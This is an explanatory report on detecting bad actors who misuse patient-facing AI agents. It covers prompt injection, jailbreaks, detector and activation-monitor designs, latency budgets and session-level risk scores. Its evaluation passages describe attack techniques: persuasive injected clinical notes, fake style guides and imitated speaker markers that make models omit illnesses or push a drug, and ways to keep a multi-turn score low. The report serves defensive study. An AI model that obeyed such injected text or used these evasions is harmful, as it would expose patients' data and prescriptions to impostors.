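# Detecting Bad Actors in Patient-Facing AI Agents

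## What patient-facing agents do and how callers misuse them

A patient-facing agent is an AI system that talks with patients or their relatives by phone or text and can act for them, for instance by booking a visit or requesting a refill. Clinics, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers use these agents to replace the phone menu and, for many calls, the receptionist. In this report, a "caller" is anyone who contacts the agent, including by text. Most callers want something ordinary, but a few want something the clinic would refuse them, such as another person's test results or a prescription they have no right to.

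Bad-actor detection means judging from a caller's behaviour whether they are trying to misuse the agent. A detector scores a message or a whole call for signs of misuse and raises a flag when the score crosses a set threshold. It may be a hand-written rule, a trained classifier or a second language model.

### One refill call, step by step

Suppose a woman phones her clinic because she has nearly run out of blood pressure tablets. In the usual design, software first turns her speech into text, and every later step relies on that transcript, which can be wrong. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reported that UK patients complained an AI receptionist could not understand them, and that some skipped going to the doctor as a result. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from a taskforce of clinicians,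 informatics researchers and industry experts, lists transcript checking and secure identity verification among its safeguards for voice agents.

The text then goes to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation. The model also receives the operator's instructions, which the clinic or its supplier writes and the caller normally cannot see. These set out the agent's task and its limits. On a refill line, they might require the agent to check the caller's identity first, then ask for the drug's name and the pharmacy, and transfer the call to a nurse if the caller mentions symptoms.

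To look up a record, a language model outputs a tool call, which is a request to another system such as the health record or the appointment book. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. In our example, the first tool call compares the woman's name and date of birth with her record. According to *Amazon Connect Health*, the product page for an agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to health systems, patients verify their identity once and can then request a refill, book a visit and reset a portal password in the same call. This is convenient for the woman with the tablets, but a caller who gets past the identity check by deceit also gains access to all of those functions at once.

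Harrop (2026), writing up a vendor-sponsored poll of US practice leaders, notes that refill requests often lack the dose, the pharmacy or a current medication list. He adds that they need a clinician's sign-off and frequently overlap with symptom questions from people who have run out of medication and feel worse. The phone agent he describes collects the missing details and writes a structured summary for staff. AWS sends every request for a controlled substance, and every medication consultation, to a pharmacist. After the model produces its reply, speech software reads it aloud. One message from the caller plus the agent's answer makes one turn.

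The lookup has also brought protected health information into the conversation, meaning health data that is tied to an identifiable person and covered by the US privacy law HIPAA. Tools can return far more of it than the task needs. In an example on AWS's public-sector blog, a caseworker's agent checks whether a plan should authorise an MRI scan, and the eligibility tool returns the full member record, with social security number, address and claims history. That agent serves staff, but a patient-facing agent that received the same excess data could mistakenly disclose it to whoever is calling in a single reply.

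The weak point of these agents is that the operator's instructions, the caller's words and the tool results all reach the model as text. Developers label each part and train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text or speech that tries to make a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's. A jailbreak is a related attack in which someone words a request so that the model produces something its training or rules forbid. The same message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

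Operators therefore add guardrails, which are checks that limit the model's inputs, outputs and actions. *Designing responsible guardrails for Healthcare AI agents* (Boyle, 2026) describes the checks used at Health Note, a company that sells agents for patient access. Some run while the model writes its reply, to save time, while others examine the finished reply just before delivery and can hold back an action.

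A phone agent depends more on its guardrails than a patient-portal agent does, because it starts each call without knowing who the caller is. Emmie, an assistant by the health-record company Epic, works inside the patient portal, where the patient has already logged in. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart*, it draws only on information that the patient can already see there, under the account's existing permissions.

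### How widely clinics use them

Surveys show modest adoption among healthcare organisations. Eliciting Insights, a market research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems in 2026 and found that 25% had administrative AI chatbots (Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026)). *Agentic Impact for Intake and Beyond* (2026), a report by MGMA, the US association of medical practice managers, found that 17% of 302 leaders at smaller practices were piloting or already using AI agents for phone or fax in spring 2026. An AI vendor supported the report. The 17% includes fax agents and pilots, so the share with a phone agent in full service must be smaller. Harrop (2026), an article on front-office automation, reports an April 2025 poll in which 19% of medical groups had chatbots or virtual assistants for patients.

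The research firm KLAS found far lower use when it interviewed more than 3,000 people about healthcare AI. Only 17 of them mentioned agentic AI, and a single organisation was using it, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a clinic may run a booking bot without thinking of it as "agentic". At the other extreme, Hyro's *2026 Healthcare AI Agent Benchmark Report* (2026) states that 94% of health systems consider AI agents critical to patient-facing operations. Hyro sells such agents, and the figure measures opinion, not use.

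The suppliers themselves count calls, and their totals are large. All of the following are company figures:

- MUSC Health in South Carolina has used a voice agent for more than 2.2 million patient calls since 2024 and extended it to pharmacy refill lines in July 2026 (SoundHound AI's *MUSC Health expands use of SoundHound’s AI agent platform* (2026)).
- Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* gives more than 200 million patient interactions across over 1,000 specialised agents, none of which, the company states, diagnose or prescribe.
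- Parlance's *2 Billion Calls* (2026) puts that company's total at 1.9 billion. At the stated rate of six calls a second this would take about ten years, and the firm is more than thirty years old, so much of the total very likely belongs to older speech-recognition systems.

Tampa General, a seven-hospital system in Florida where callers used to abandon about 40,000 calls a month, now uses a voice agent to answer every incoming call (healthsystemCIO.com's *Tampa General’s Arnold Says Voice Agent Hitting Right Notes* (2026)). In the UK, an AI receptionist called EMMA takes calls for practices with about one million patients (NDTV's *Meet EMMA*). The insurance agency eHealth, which struggled with call volume during Medicare enrolment, has moved a voice agent from pilot to full-time use (Vartabedian's *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (2026)).

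The range of tasks is widening too. In November 2026 AWS announced that its agent can now handle whole inbound calls covering several requests. The company claims that verification by the agent frees about 630 staff hours a week at UC San Diego Health, at roughly a minute saved per call (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). That would imply some 38,000 calls a week. Catholic Health, on Long Island, is extending its agents to about 600,000 calls a year, starting with identity authentication, triage and routing (Becker's Hospital Review, *Eliminating patient hold times*). Only a minority of US providers still use agents, but at a large health system that has one, the agent may well decide whether a caller is who they claim to be.

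### What a misuser can gain

The most obvious target for misuse is patient records. Thieves can use a diagnosis, an address or an insurance number, and someone trying to find a patient can use the time of an appointment. Callers can also misuse the agent's ability to act, by having a refill sent to a different pharmacy, cancelling a patient's operation or booking a block of appointments that nobody intends to keep. Password resets deserve particular attention because they can give an impostor access that lasts long after the call. AWS's agent sends a reset link by email or text message after verification, and an impostor who can get such a link sent somewhere they control can get into the portal and see everything in it.

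Advice is a less tangible gain. Advice about a dose carries more weight from a clinic's own phone line than from a public chatbot because it seems to have a clinician's authority. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, found patients three times more likely to trust an agent in their doctor's secure portal than a public chatbot (*Patients Trust Their Doctor's AI Agents 3x More Than Public AI*, 2026). A bad actor might want to use that authority for their own purposes, or to record the clinic's agent giving dangerous advice.

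A caller who obtains the operator's instructions can learn how the other defences work, for example which details the identity check accepts or which words trigger a transfer. Some callers only take up staff time, whether or not they mean to, but at a busy practice a bogus call that reaches a human keeps a patient waiting. In the MGMA survey, 59% of practices took more than 300 calls on a business day, and 36% reported that at least 11% of calls at peak times went unanswered or to voicemail.

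### The four kinds of attempt

Boyle sorts these aims into four kinds: tricking the agent into doing something it should not do, forcing it off topic, getting it to reveal sensitive information, and pushing it into what he calls "unsafe medical territory". He writes that Health Note's detection "evaluates intent early and continuously", and that after a flag the agent can deflect, restrict certain actions or hand the call to a human.

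Boyle's description of the problem is useful, and the four kinds cover most of what the later sections deal with, but it is thin evidence that anyone has solved the problem. He is writing on his company's own website and does not describe the detector's method, including what input the detector uses, how it combines one turn with the next, or where the threshold lies. He also gives no error rates, so a clinic cannot tell how many misusers the detector misses or how many honest patients it flags.

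According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*, the service's guardrails block toxicity, harmful content, prompt and system injection, verification bypass, insurance fraud and certain keywords, in both input and output. Most of these are types of content or techniques, whereas Health Note's categories are types of behaviour. Verification bypass and insurance fraud are also more specific than any of Boyle's four, and AWS's list omits off-topic use. AWS publishes no error rates alongside the list.

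The four kinds of misuse overlap. A caller who tricks the agent into skipping the identity check usually wants to extract information, and a long detour off topic can be idle play or the start of another kind of misuse. Most people who lead an agent into medical territory are ill or worried. For them, the agent can decide what to do from the subject of the question, without judging intent. Health Note's separate guardrail for clinical questions works this way, reacting to chest pain, side effects or a request for advice whoever is asking.

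### Who makes the attempts

The fraudster wants data or goods they can turn into money. They often already have some of a victim's details, need the agent to supply or confirm the rest, and may spread the attempt over several calls.

An estranged relative is harder to stop at the identity check. A former husband, for example, knows the patient's date of birth, her old address and perhaps the name of her family doctor, but he doesn't have permission to get her information. He may calmly ask for one small detail, such as whether she is still coming in on Thursday.

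A caller seeking controlled drugs improperly may be using their real identity and have a real record and prescription, so verifying identity won't detect the misuse. The signs are in the request, such as an early refill or a claim of lost tablets, but honest patients lose tablets too. Under AWS's rule, a pharmacist handles every controlled-substance request, so the agent doesn't have to guess the caller's motive.

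Pranksters want a funny or embarrassing recording and are the most likely to drag the agent off topic. Security testers deliberately behave like attackers. The clinic may have hired them, or they may be independent researchers who publish what they find, as some did with the prescription-renewal service Doctronic. A detector that flags a tester is working correctly, even though the tester means no harm.

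An automated caller is a program that dials or types by itself. It can easily try hundreds of small variations on a request. Automation alone is a weak sign of hostility, because a patient may also use software to place the call. Neither Boyle nor AWS gives figures for how often each of these types of caller appears.

### Honest callers with tampered messages

In all of these cases, the person in the conversation makes the attempt, but prompt injection can also come from a third party. A patient who wants help with a bill might paste an email into the clinic's chat, or upload a letter, without knowing that someone else has put instructions in it for AI systems to do something unrelated.

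When a patient unknowingly passes on text that a third party has tampered with, a detector of caller intent may well attribute the injection attempt to the patient. If the agent then withdraws functions from the patient or treats them as hostile, it punishes the victim and leaves the third party free to try again through the next patient. A better-designed system records where each piece of text came from (typed by the caller, copied from a document, or returned by a tool), so it can discard the tampered passage and keep helping the patient. This is easier in chat, where an upload arrives as a separate file, than on the phone, where a letter the patient reads aloud ends up in the same transcript as their own words.

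Patient data can also end up in the wrong place by accident. In AWS's example of the caseworker's agent, someone had mistakenly uploaded a case note, which brought an unrelated patient's data into the conversation.

### Behaviour and intent

A detector has to infer a caller's purpose from their words, the order and timing of those words, the number of failed identity checks, the functions the caller asks for and perhaps the phone number. The same behaviour can fit several purposes. Three wrong dates of birth in a row could come from a fraudster who is guessing, a son who is unsure of his father's birth year, or a patient who gives the correct date each time but whose accent causes speech software errors.

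The problem commonly arises when someone calls about another person. One EMMA user in NDTV's article is a 70-year-old woman who cares for a brother with complex medical needs. A carer's call about someone else's tablets can produce nearly the same transcript as a call from a relative whom the patient has cut off. The calls differ in whether the patient has consented, which may be on file but can't be established from what the caller says.

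A flag is therefore best read as a sign that a message or call resembles others that turned out to be misuse. How good the resemblance is depends on what the detector compares, and the smallest unit it can compare is a single message.

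## How a single message is judged

The woman with the blood pressure tablets has passed the identity check, and the agent has found her prescription. She then asks, "Could you send it to the pharmacy on Mill Road this time?" Patients move house and pharmacies run out of stock, so nearly everyone who asks this is honest, but a thief who wanted her tablets would ask the same thing. The detector has about a second to decide whether the agent may go ahead.

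### What goes in and what comes out

The detector's main input is the transcript of her sentence. A better-equipped detector also receives the speech recogniser's confidence in each word, the agent's previous question (needed to interpret an answer like "yes"), the caller's number, the result of the identity check, and the tool call the agent is about to make, in this case a change of pharmacy on one prescription. The phone number is weak evidence, because callers can fake it and relatives share phones. The tool call is often the most useful item, because it has a fixed format, specifies the record and the action, and shows what the agent is about to do, however the caller persuaded it.

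The detector uses these inputs to compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each category of misuse it covers. The score measures resemblance to earlier misuse, so a fraud score of 0.3 can be read as a 30% chance that this woman is a thief only if the developer has compared past scores with what those callers turned out to be doing. The operator can set a different threshold for each action, so that 0.3 is low enough to allow moving an appointment but too high to allow redirecting a refill.

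The detector returns the category, the score and sometimes a written reason. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Hippocratic AI's phone system, in which specialist models answer in fixed fields and ordinary software reads those fields to decide what happens next. A written reason mainly helps staff who review calls later. Language models can give a plausible reason for a score they reached in some other way, so reviewers still need to look at the transcript.

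### Four kinds of detector

The speeds below are estimates from the amount of computation each kind needs.

| Detector | Cost per message | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing | Instant, in practice | The caller uses different words |
| Small trained classifier | Very low | Usually faster than the agent's reply | Misses attempts unlike its training examples |
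| Second language model with the written policy | A fraction of a cent | Similar to the agent's reply | Accepts the same plausible story as the agent |
| Activation monitor | Almost nothing for a simple one, more than the reply itself for one that writes descriptions | Varies in the same way | Misses manipulation that leaves little trace inside the model |

Rules work best where the clinic can state its policy exactly. "No change of pharmacy before the identity check" requires no guess about intent, and a caller can't argue with it. Rules about wording are much weaker. AWS's guardrails include keyword blocking, for example, but a caller can use a synonym, and on the phone the speech recogniser may mistranscribe the keyword.

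A small classifier learns from labelled examples instead. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), alongside a detector about eighty times larger and a language model instructed to find and remove injected text. The tests used groups of medical AI agents answering exam questions about a patient, rather than conversations on a phone line. The researchers added a passage to the patient's record that argued for a wrong answer, then counted how many previously correct answers changed to the attacker's choice.

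In one group of agents, built on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases without a defence. The small classifier and the larger detector reduced this by almost the same amount, to 36.3% and 37.0%, although the detector is eighty times the size. The language model filter reduced it to 23.9%.

The kind of passage mattered much more. The best existing defence stopped every passage that gave the model an order, but a note attributing the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists still succeeded in 44% of cases. The language model filter flagged nothing in two further test sets of persuasive text. The equivalent on a refill line is a caller who says that the doctor has already approved the change. That statement is quite often true, and it contains no command or strange formatting.

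Both trained detectors did well on clean records. The agents gave no answer when a detector flagged a record, so a false flag on a question they would have got right would have lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy did not change. However, exam questions are far tidier than a worried patient's speech, so this result is weak evidence about false flags on a real phone line.

A second language model can read the message alongside the clinic's written policy and judge whether the request breaks that policy. It can handle new wording, and the clinic can change its judgments by editing the policy. A persuasive story can fool it, but Sakib and colleagues found a way to reduce this weakness. When agents had followed an injected passage, the researchers separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the passage, and it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases.

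Their own defence does this routinely. One model separates the findings in the record from the clinical judgments, another checks the judgments against the findings alone, and the agents decide again without the judgments that fail. With this defence, the attack success rate in the Llama group fell to 7.4%. In a smaller test on another model, attackers who could rewrite their text up to five times after seeing the answer still succeeded in 27–35% of cases.

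A patient-facing agent could borrow the principle by giving the checking model the caller's claim and the relevant record, without the rest of the caller's argument. If the caller says the doctor approved a new pharmacy, the checker looks for the approval. But this kind of check can also reject true information. When Sakib and colleagues added true notes to the records, the accuracy of one group rose from 89% to 98%, but it was only 93% with the defence running, because the checker threw out true notes that it couldn't confirm. In a clinic, the checker would likewise reject a true claim of approval if the doctor gave it an hour ago and hadn't yet written it down.

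The time needed to check every message is a harder constraint than the cost, which is unlikely to be an obstacle. The defence used about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per record, at roughly $2 per 1,000 records. Checks of that length on every turn of a twenty-turn call would cost four cents in total, or $12 a day for a practice with 300 daily calls.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what the model has read. A monitor can examine these activations alongside the words or instead of them. The simplest version is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites one called PIShield, which detects injected instructions with an average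 false positive rate of 0.5% and misses 1.4% of them. PIShield works before the model has written any reply. However, each such classifier covers only one property of one model and outputs only a number.

Hauke and colleagues wanted a monitor whose output a clinician could read. They ran medical tasks on Gemma-3-27B, an open model, and recorded the activations at layer 41 of 62. A second model, which other researchers had already trained for this, turned the activations at each token of the answer into a short English description. A third model acted as judge and read either the descriptions or the answer. It never read the original input, because an injected instruction there could have misled it too. The judge's prompt described the types of attack in general terms, so the results apply to known types.

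The test material was 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images, each in a clean version and in versions with hidden instructions. Some instructions told the model to leave illnesses out of a summary, and others told it to recommend a particular drug. The researchers delivered them either as a fake house style guide or as text imitating the markers that separate speakers in the model's input.

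With the letters, the judge caught the style-guide version of the omission attack in 49 of 50 cases when it read the descriptions and in 2 of 50 when it read the answers. For the imitated markers, it caught 45 from the descriptions and 1 from the answers. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions, which is understandable, since a fluent summary gives no sign of what is missing.

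The drug attack was harder to detect. Working from the descriptions, the judge caught the style-guide version in 39 of 50 letters. It did worst on the most effective version, the imitated markers, catching only 7 of 50 letters even though the model had recommended the drug in all of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge could not distinguish letters with this attack from clean ones, flagging 6 of 50 in each group. Its 12% false positive rate there shows that the near-zero rates the researchers report for Gemma, where it flagged at most 2 of 50 clean letters, do not hold for every model.

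A smaller experiment comes closer to judging a caller's message. The researchers gave Gemma 20 blatantly unsafe medical requests and 20 harmless questions. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. While the model was still reading, the descriptions showed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for the six it went on to fulfil, but for none of the harmless questions. A monitor could in principle use this signal to stop a bad reply before the model writes it. Hauke and colleagues warn that the signal alone would fire too often on harmless but sensitive material, and a patient line receives mostly such material.

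None of the attacks in the study came from a caller. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs two passes through the model and a written description for every token of the answer. It requires the model's activations too, which a clinic that rents a closed model normally can't see. The simple linear classifier looks more practical for live calls if the supplier runs an open model, and the written descriptions might be useful for reviewing suspicious calls afterwards.

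### Beside the reply or in front of it

According to Boyle, Health Note runs some checks in parallel with the reply and others before it. A parallel check starts on the caller's message at the same moment as the agent's model, so a fast detector adds no delay. If the detector is slower than the reply, its result can only affect the next turn, after the caller has heard the reply. A check that runs before the reply delays everything, including any tool call, until it has passed.

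*Voice, Safety, and Latency* (Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri, 2026), written by engineers at Hippocratic AI, puts the longest silence that still feels like live conversation at 1.5 seconds. It allows 30–150 milliseconds for capturing the audio, 100–500 for speech recognition, 200–2,000 for the language model, 100–400 for producing speech, and 40–200 for the network and playback. Without the language model, the midpoints of these ranges add up to 760 milliseconds. For the model, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) sets a target median of 500 milliseconds until the first token. The total is 1.26 seconds, which leaves 240 milliseconds for everything else.

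Suppose a small classifier takes 50 milliseconds and a second language model takes 500. These assumed figures illustrate how much the placement matters.

| Arrangement | Silence before the agent speaks |
|---|---|
| No check | 1.26 seconds |
| Classifier first, then the reply | 1.31 seconds |
| Second language model beside the reply | 1.26 seconds |
| Second language model after the reply | At least 1.76 seconds |

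The last figure is a minimum because the checker needs at least a sentence to read, and the agent's model takes time to write one. The figures are also typical values, and on a slow turn the language model alone can take the whole 1.5 seconds.

A sensible design therefore screens the caller's words while the agent prepares its reply, and reserves blocking checks for replies and actions that could do real harm. Redirecting a prescription is a good candidate for a blocking check, since the agent can say "let me look at that for you" while the check runs. Muppalla and colleagues observe that a three-second pause feels rude on the phone but looks like thinking in a chat window, so a chat agent can delay far more of its replies for checking.

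### Polaris, from 2024 to 2026

Hippocratic AI's Polaris uses both arrangements. In the 2024 version, a primary model of 70 to 100 billion parameters held the conversation, and specialist models of 50 to 100 billion handled medication, laboratory results, privacy and other subjects. The primary model waited for a specialist when its reply depended on the answer. Other specialists worked in the background and supplied results for a later turn. Several specialists had a detector that flagged their subject when it came up and an evaluator that then did the detailed work. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) listed false alarms from these detectors as a problem because the false alarms fed irrelevant instructions to the primary model.

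The 2024 paper also proposes keeping all patient data out of the primary model's input until the caller has passed the identity check. The model doesn't even have the correct date of birth, so it forwards the caller's answer to a separate component, which compares it with the database. This does more for privacy than a detector could, since no trick can get a model to disclose data it doesn't have.

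Hippocratic AI says the system has since grown to more than five trillion parameters in its current version, Polaris 5.0, including a primary model of 700 billion. In the conference talk *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, Muppalla (2026) described one central model and 30 specialists per conversation. The specialists all run at once, and each quickly checks whether it has anything relevant to add and drops out if not. The second part of *Voice, Safety, and Latency* (Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri, 2026) explains that some supervisors are hard gates, which block unsafe output such as incorrect medication guidance before the patient hears it. Others watch the conversation and step in on a later turn.

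Polaris also checks tool calls against the systems they are supposed to change. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report that in audited scheduling calls, the agent wrongly told patients it had booked an appointment in 0.49% of cases without a live check and 0.13% with one. Checks after the call found the remaining errors within minutes, early enough for staff to call the patient back. These errors involved no bad actor, but a similar comparison could catch a caller who has talked the agent into an action that the clinic's records don't support.

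Hippocratic AI's engineers report that Polaris 5.0 takes 1.5 seconds to start speaking, which is the limit they set, so any further hard gate would have to take time from another component. The architecture is a good example of where checks can go. The engineers also report 99.89% clinical accuracy in test calls, but neither of their two posts gives a rate for catching callers who misuse the agent.

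### What speech adds

Everything so far assumes that the patient's speech has been transcribed correctly. According to Muppalla and colleagues, general speech recognition is about 95% accurate in everyday conversation but can fall to 70–80% in clinical settings without special training. Mukherjee and colleagues measured a word error rate of 15.69% for a commercial recogniser on medical speech and 7.76% for their own, still about one word in thirteen. Short answers are especially prone to error. For example, "no" can become "now", and the Spanish "sí" can become the letter C. Polaris rechecks one-word answers against the rest of the conversation, which reduced errors on them from 2.4% to 0.2% and takes another 100 milliseconds.

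A wrong transcript can hide an attempt at misuse or make an honest sentence look bizarre. When the recogniser has low confidence, the agent should therefore ask again, not raise the score. Polaris, for example, asks a short question when a drug name or identifier is unclear.

Polaris also gives its recogniser the patient's own details, which helps honest callers but could weaken an identity check. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, the agent asks a caller to confirm an address. The recogniser transcribes the reply as "Gear Boulevard" without the patient's details, but as "Geary Blvd", which matches the record, when it has them. This correction is a real improvement for a patient with a strong accent, but it might also help an impostor who has the address slightly wrong. A cautious operator would withhold the patient's details from the recogniser until the identity check is over,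 just as the 2024 design withheld them from the primary model.

Background voices can make it unclear who said what. On real calls, the commercial recogniser's error rate in picking out the main speaker was 15.0%, against 2.4% for the newer Polaris component. A second voice giving answers might belong to someone coaching an impostor, or to a daughter helping her deaf father. A television can also add sentences to the transcript that nobody in the room said.

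A caller who says "I want to take all of them" and pauses for breath may be about to add "back to the pharmacy". If the software treats the pause as the end of the turn, the detector scores only the first half of the message, which sounds like an overdose threat. The 2024 Polaris system restarted its processing when the caller began speaking again. A detector likewise needs to discard its first verdict and score the whole message.

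A spoken prompt injection probably loses some of the tricks available in writing, because a speech recogniser that outputs plain words rarely preserves odd characters or imitated speaker markers. Their loss also removes clues that a text classifier may rely on. Transcription preserves persuasion very well, and the detectors in the exam-question experiments missed persuasion.

Some suppliers analyse the sound itself. Modulate's *Agentic AI Guardrails* lists abnormal pacing, stress-related changes in pitch and call-centre noise as signs of vishing (attempts to obtain sensitive information by voice). Its signs that someone is manipulating an AI agent include strategic pauses and an adversarial tone. These signs are a poor fit for a clinic, because sick people sound stressed and, as Muppalla and colleagues point out, patients often pause just before admitting something sensitive, such as having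 stopped their medication. A detector could easily mistake that pause for a strategic one. Modulate's page gives no accuracy figures, and without error rates from real patient calls, a clinic has little reason to let tone of voice alone raise a flag.

### The message that looks innocent

A thief who passed the identity check with stolen details could make the same request about Mill Road as a real patient, so even a perfect transcript doesn't show which one is calling. From that sentence alone, a detector can catch the thief only by also flagging every patient who has moved house. A larger model wouldn't solve this, because the message doesn't contain the information that separates the two callers.

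The same is true of a caller who asks whether the clinic still has the old phone number on file. Muppalla and colleagues acknowledge that callers who conceal their intent over several turns can expose risks that single-turn checks miss. The request to use Mill Road would look more suspicious if the caller had needed three attempts to give the correct date of birth and had then changed the phone number on the record.

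## How intent is tracked over a whole call

Every day, honest patients fumble a date of birth, change their phone number or switch pharmacies, so a detector that scores one message at a time would probably let the Mill Road caller through at each step. A session score is a running estimate of risk based on the whole call so far, so it can also account for how rarely an honest patient does all three in one call.

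### How small clues add up

Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine clues like these. It starts with the share of callers who are hostile, expressed as odds (the chance that a caller is hostile divided by the chance that she is honest). After each turn, it multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the caller's behaviour if she is hostile divided by its probability if she is honest.

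In the table below, 0.5% of callers are hostile and the three turns have likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a clinic.

| Turn | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability that the caller is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the call | – | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Third attempt at the date of birth | 3 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| New phone number | 4 | 0.060 | 5.7% |
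| New pharmacy | 5 | 0.302 | 23% |

On its own, the pharmacy request would have raised the probability that the caller is hostile from 0.5% to only 2.5%. All three steps together raise it to 23%, so more than three in four callers who behave this way are still honest. Among 10,000 callers, 50 would be hostile. If 60% of those and 1% of honest callers took all three steps, the clinic would see 30 hostile callers and about 100 honest ones. A 23% probability justifies another check before the agent redirects the prescription, but it is a poor basis for treating the caller as a criminal.

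Among honest callers, one step can make the next more likely, but multiplying the ratios assumes it doesn't. Someone who has just moved house often changes both her phone number and her pharmacy, so after the first change the second is weak evidence of bad intent. If the second change's ratio is really 1.5, the final probability is 8.3% instead of 23%. To account for this, a developer needs ratios for sequences of behaviour, which require data from many calls whose outcome is known.

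Averaging the scores of the individual messages avoids the multiplication but ignores persistence. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that a caller who makes a mildly suspicious request twenty times gets the same average as one who makes it once. Corll's formula combines the highest score of any turn with a measure of persistence and the variety of suspicious categories. On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 ordinary ones, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the rest. At the 0.5% rate in the example, it would catch 45 hostile callers and flag 119 honest ones in every 10,000. The attacks came from a collection of jailbreak prompts, which are much easier to recognise than an estranged husband's polite question about an appointment.

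### Three signals from one conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) studies conversations that violate a policy as a whole even though each turn, scored alone, stays below the threshold. A user might split a forbidden request into harmless pieces, gradually get the model to stop refusing, or collect minor facts about one person until they form a profile. The method computes three signals after every turn.

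The first is semantic drift. A small model converts the user's stated purpose into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning, and later does the same for a summary of the conversation so far. Drift depends on the angle between the two lists:

drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the original purpose and eₜ is the embedding of the summary at turn t. The result is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. An honest patient who moves from discussing her refill to discussing her mother's appointment will drift too, so Mishra and colleagues don't let this signal trigger anything by itself.

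Accumulated disclosure measures what the agent has given away, so the software computes it from the agent's replies, not the caller's words. Each fact about a person has a weight of 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted.

disclosure = Σ(w × a²) / Σ(w_max)

For each person mentioned, w is the total weight of the disclosed facts, a is the fraction of that person's listed facts disclosed so far, and w_max is the weight of all the listed facts. The exponent of 2, which is adjustable, makes each further fact count for more as more are disclosed.

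For declining refusals, the software marks each reply 1 if the model refused or hedged and 0 if it complied, then fits a straight line through the marks in a six-turn window. It reverses the sign of the slope, so a falling refusal rate gives a positive number. (One passage of the paper has the marks the other way round, which would turn the signal upside down.)

The simplest session score is a weighted sum of the three:

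score = 0.35 × drift/2 + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × σ(κ × refusal decline)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and κ sets how sharply its output changes with the input. By default, the system warns when the total reaches 0.45 or when disclosure alone reaches 0.20.

### Five facts about one patient

For example, a patient's record might list five facts: her clinic, weighted 0.10; her next appointment, address and date of birth, weighted 0.20 each; and her diagnosis, weighted 0.35. The weights add up to 1.05. If the agent has disclosed the appointment and the address, w is 0.40 and a is 2/5, so the disclosure score is 0.40 × 0.16 / 1.05, or about 0.06.

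| Disclosed so far | w | a | Disclosure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0.20 | 1/5 | 0.01 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.35 | 1/5 | 0.01 |
| Appointment and address | 0.40 | 2/5 | 0.06 |
| Appointment, address and date of birth | 0.60 | 3/5 | 0.21 |
| All five | 1.05 | 5/5 | 1.00 |

The date of birth raises the score just above the 0.20 warning level. By then the agent has made three disclosures, and if the caller is the patient's former husband, disclosing the appointment alone may be a breach. A diagnosis on its own barely raises the score. The formula suits an office where each fact is harmless and only the combination is sensitive. For patient data, the clinic needs a rule that blocks any disclosure until the caller has passed the identity check.

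The weighted sum reacts even later. If the conversation has drifted by 0.4 and the refusal rate hasn't changed, drift contributes 0.07 and the refusal term contributes 0.10 (because σ of zero is 0.5), so the total after three disclosures is only 0.26. In this example, it passes 0.45 only once the agent has disclosed all five facts.

A caller could also keep the score low by spreading disclosures across many people, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. If a caller obtains one appointment time for each of ten patients, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold and the score stays at 0.01. Counting the different records opened in one call would be an easy remedy.

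The refusal signal can come too late. Mishra and colleagues calculate that it takes at least one full window to respond after refusals begin to weaken, and the default window is six turns. In VAmoS, a set of calls to AI agents, the median length is between seven and thirteen turns. If the pressure starts at turn three, the earliest warning comes at turn nine, after a seven-turn call has ended and with four turns left in a thirteen-turn call. The researchers consider a four-turn window workable, but it is noisier.

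The default warning level for this signal, 0.35, looks like a mistake because the slope can't reach it. The steepest fall that six marks can show, three refusals followed by three compliant replies, gives a slope of 0.26. The rescaled version would trigger a warning even when nothing is changing, since its value is then 0.5. A clinic adopting the method would have to choose a new level based on its own calls.

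### How well these scores work

Mishra and colleagues compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score harmless conversations higher than attacks. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't show how many honest callers a given threshold would flag.

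The training data are synthetic. A script generated 1,200 conversations from templates, each with eight user turns. Half were attacks and half were harmless "twins" on similar topics. GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates for a second version, and a larger set of 2,000 conversations included two more families of attack.

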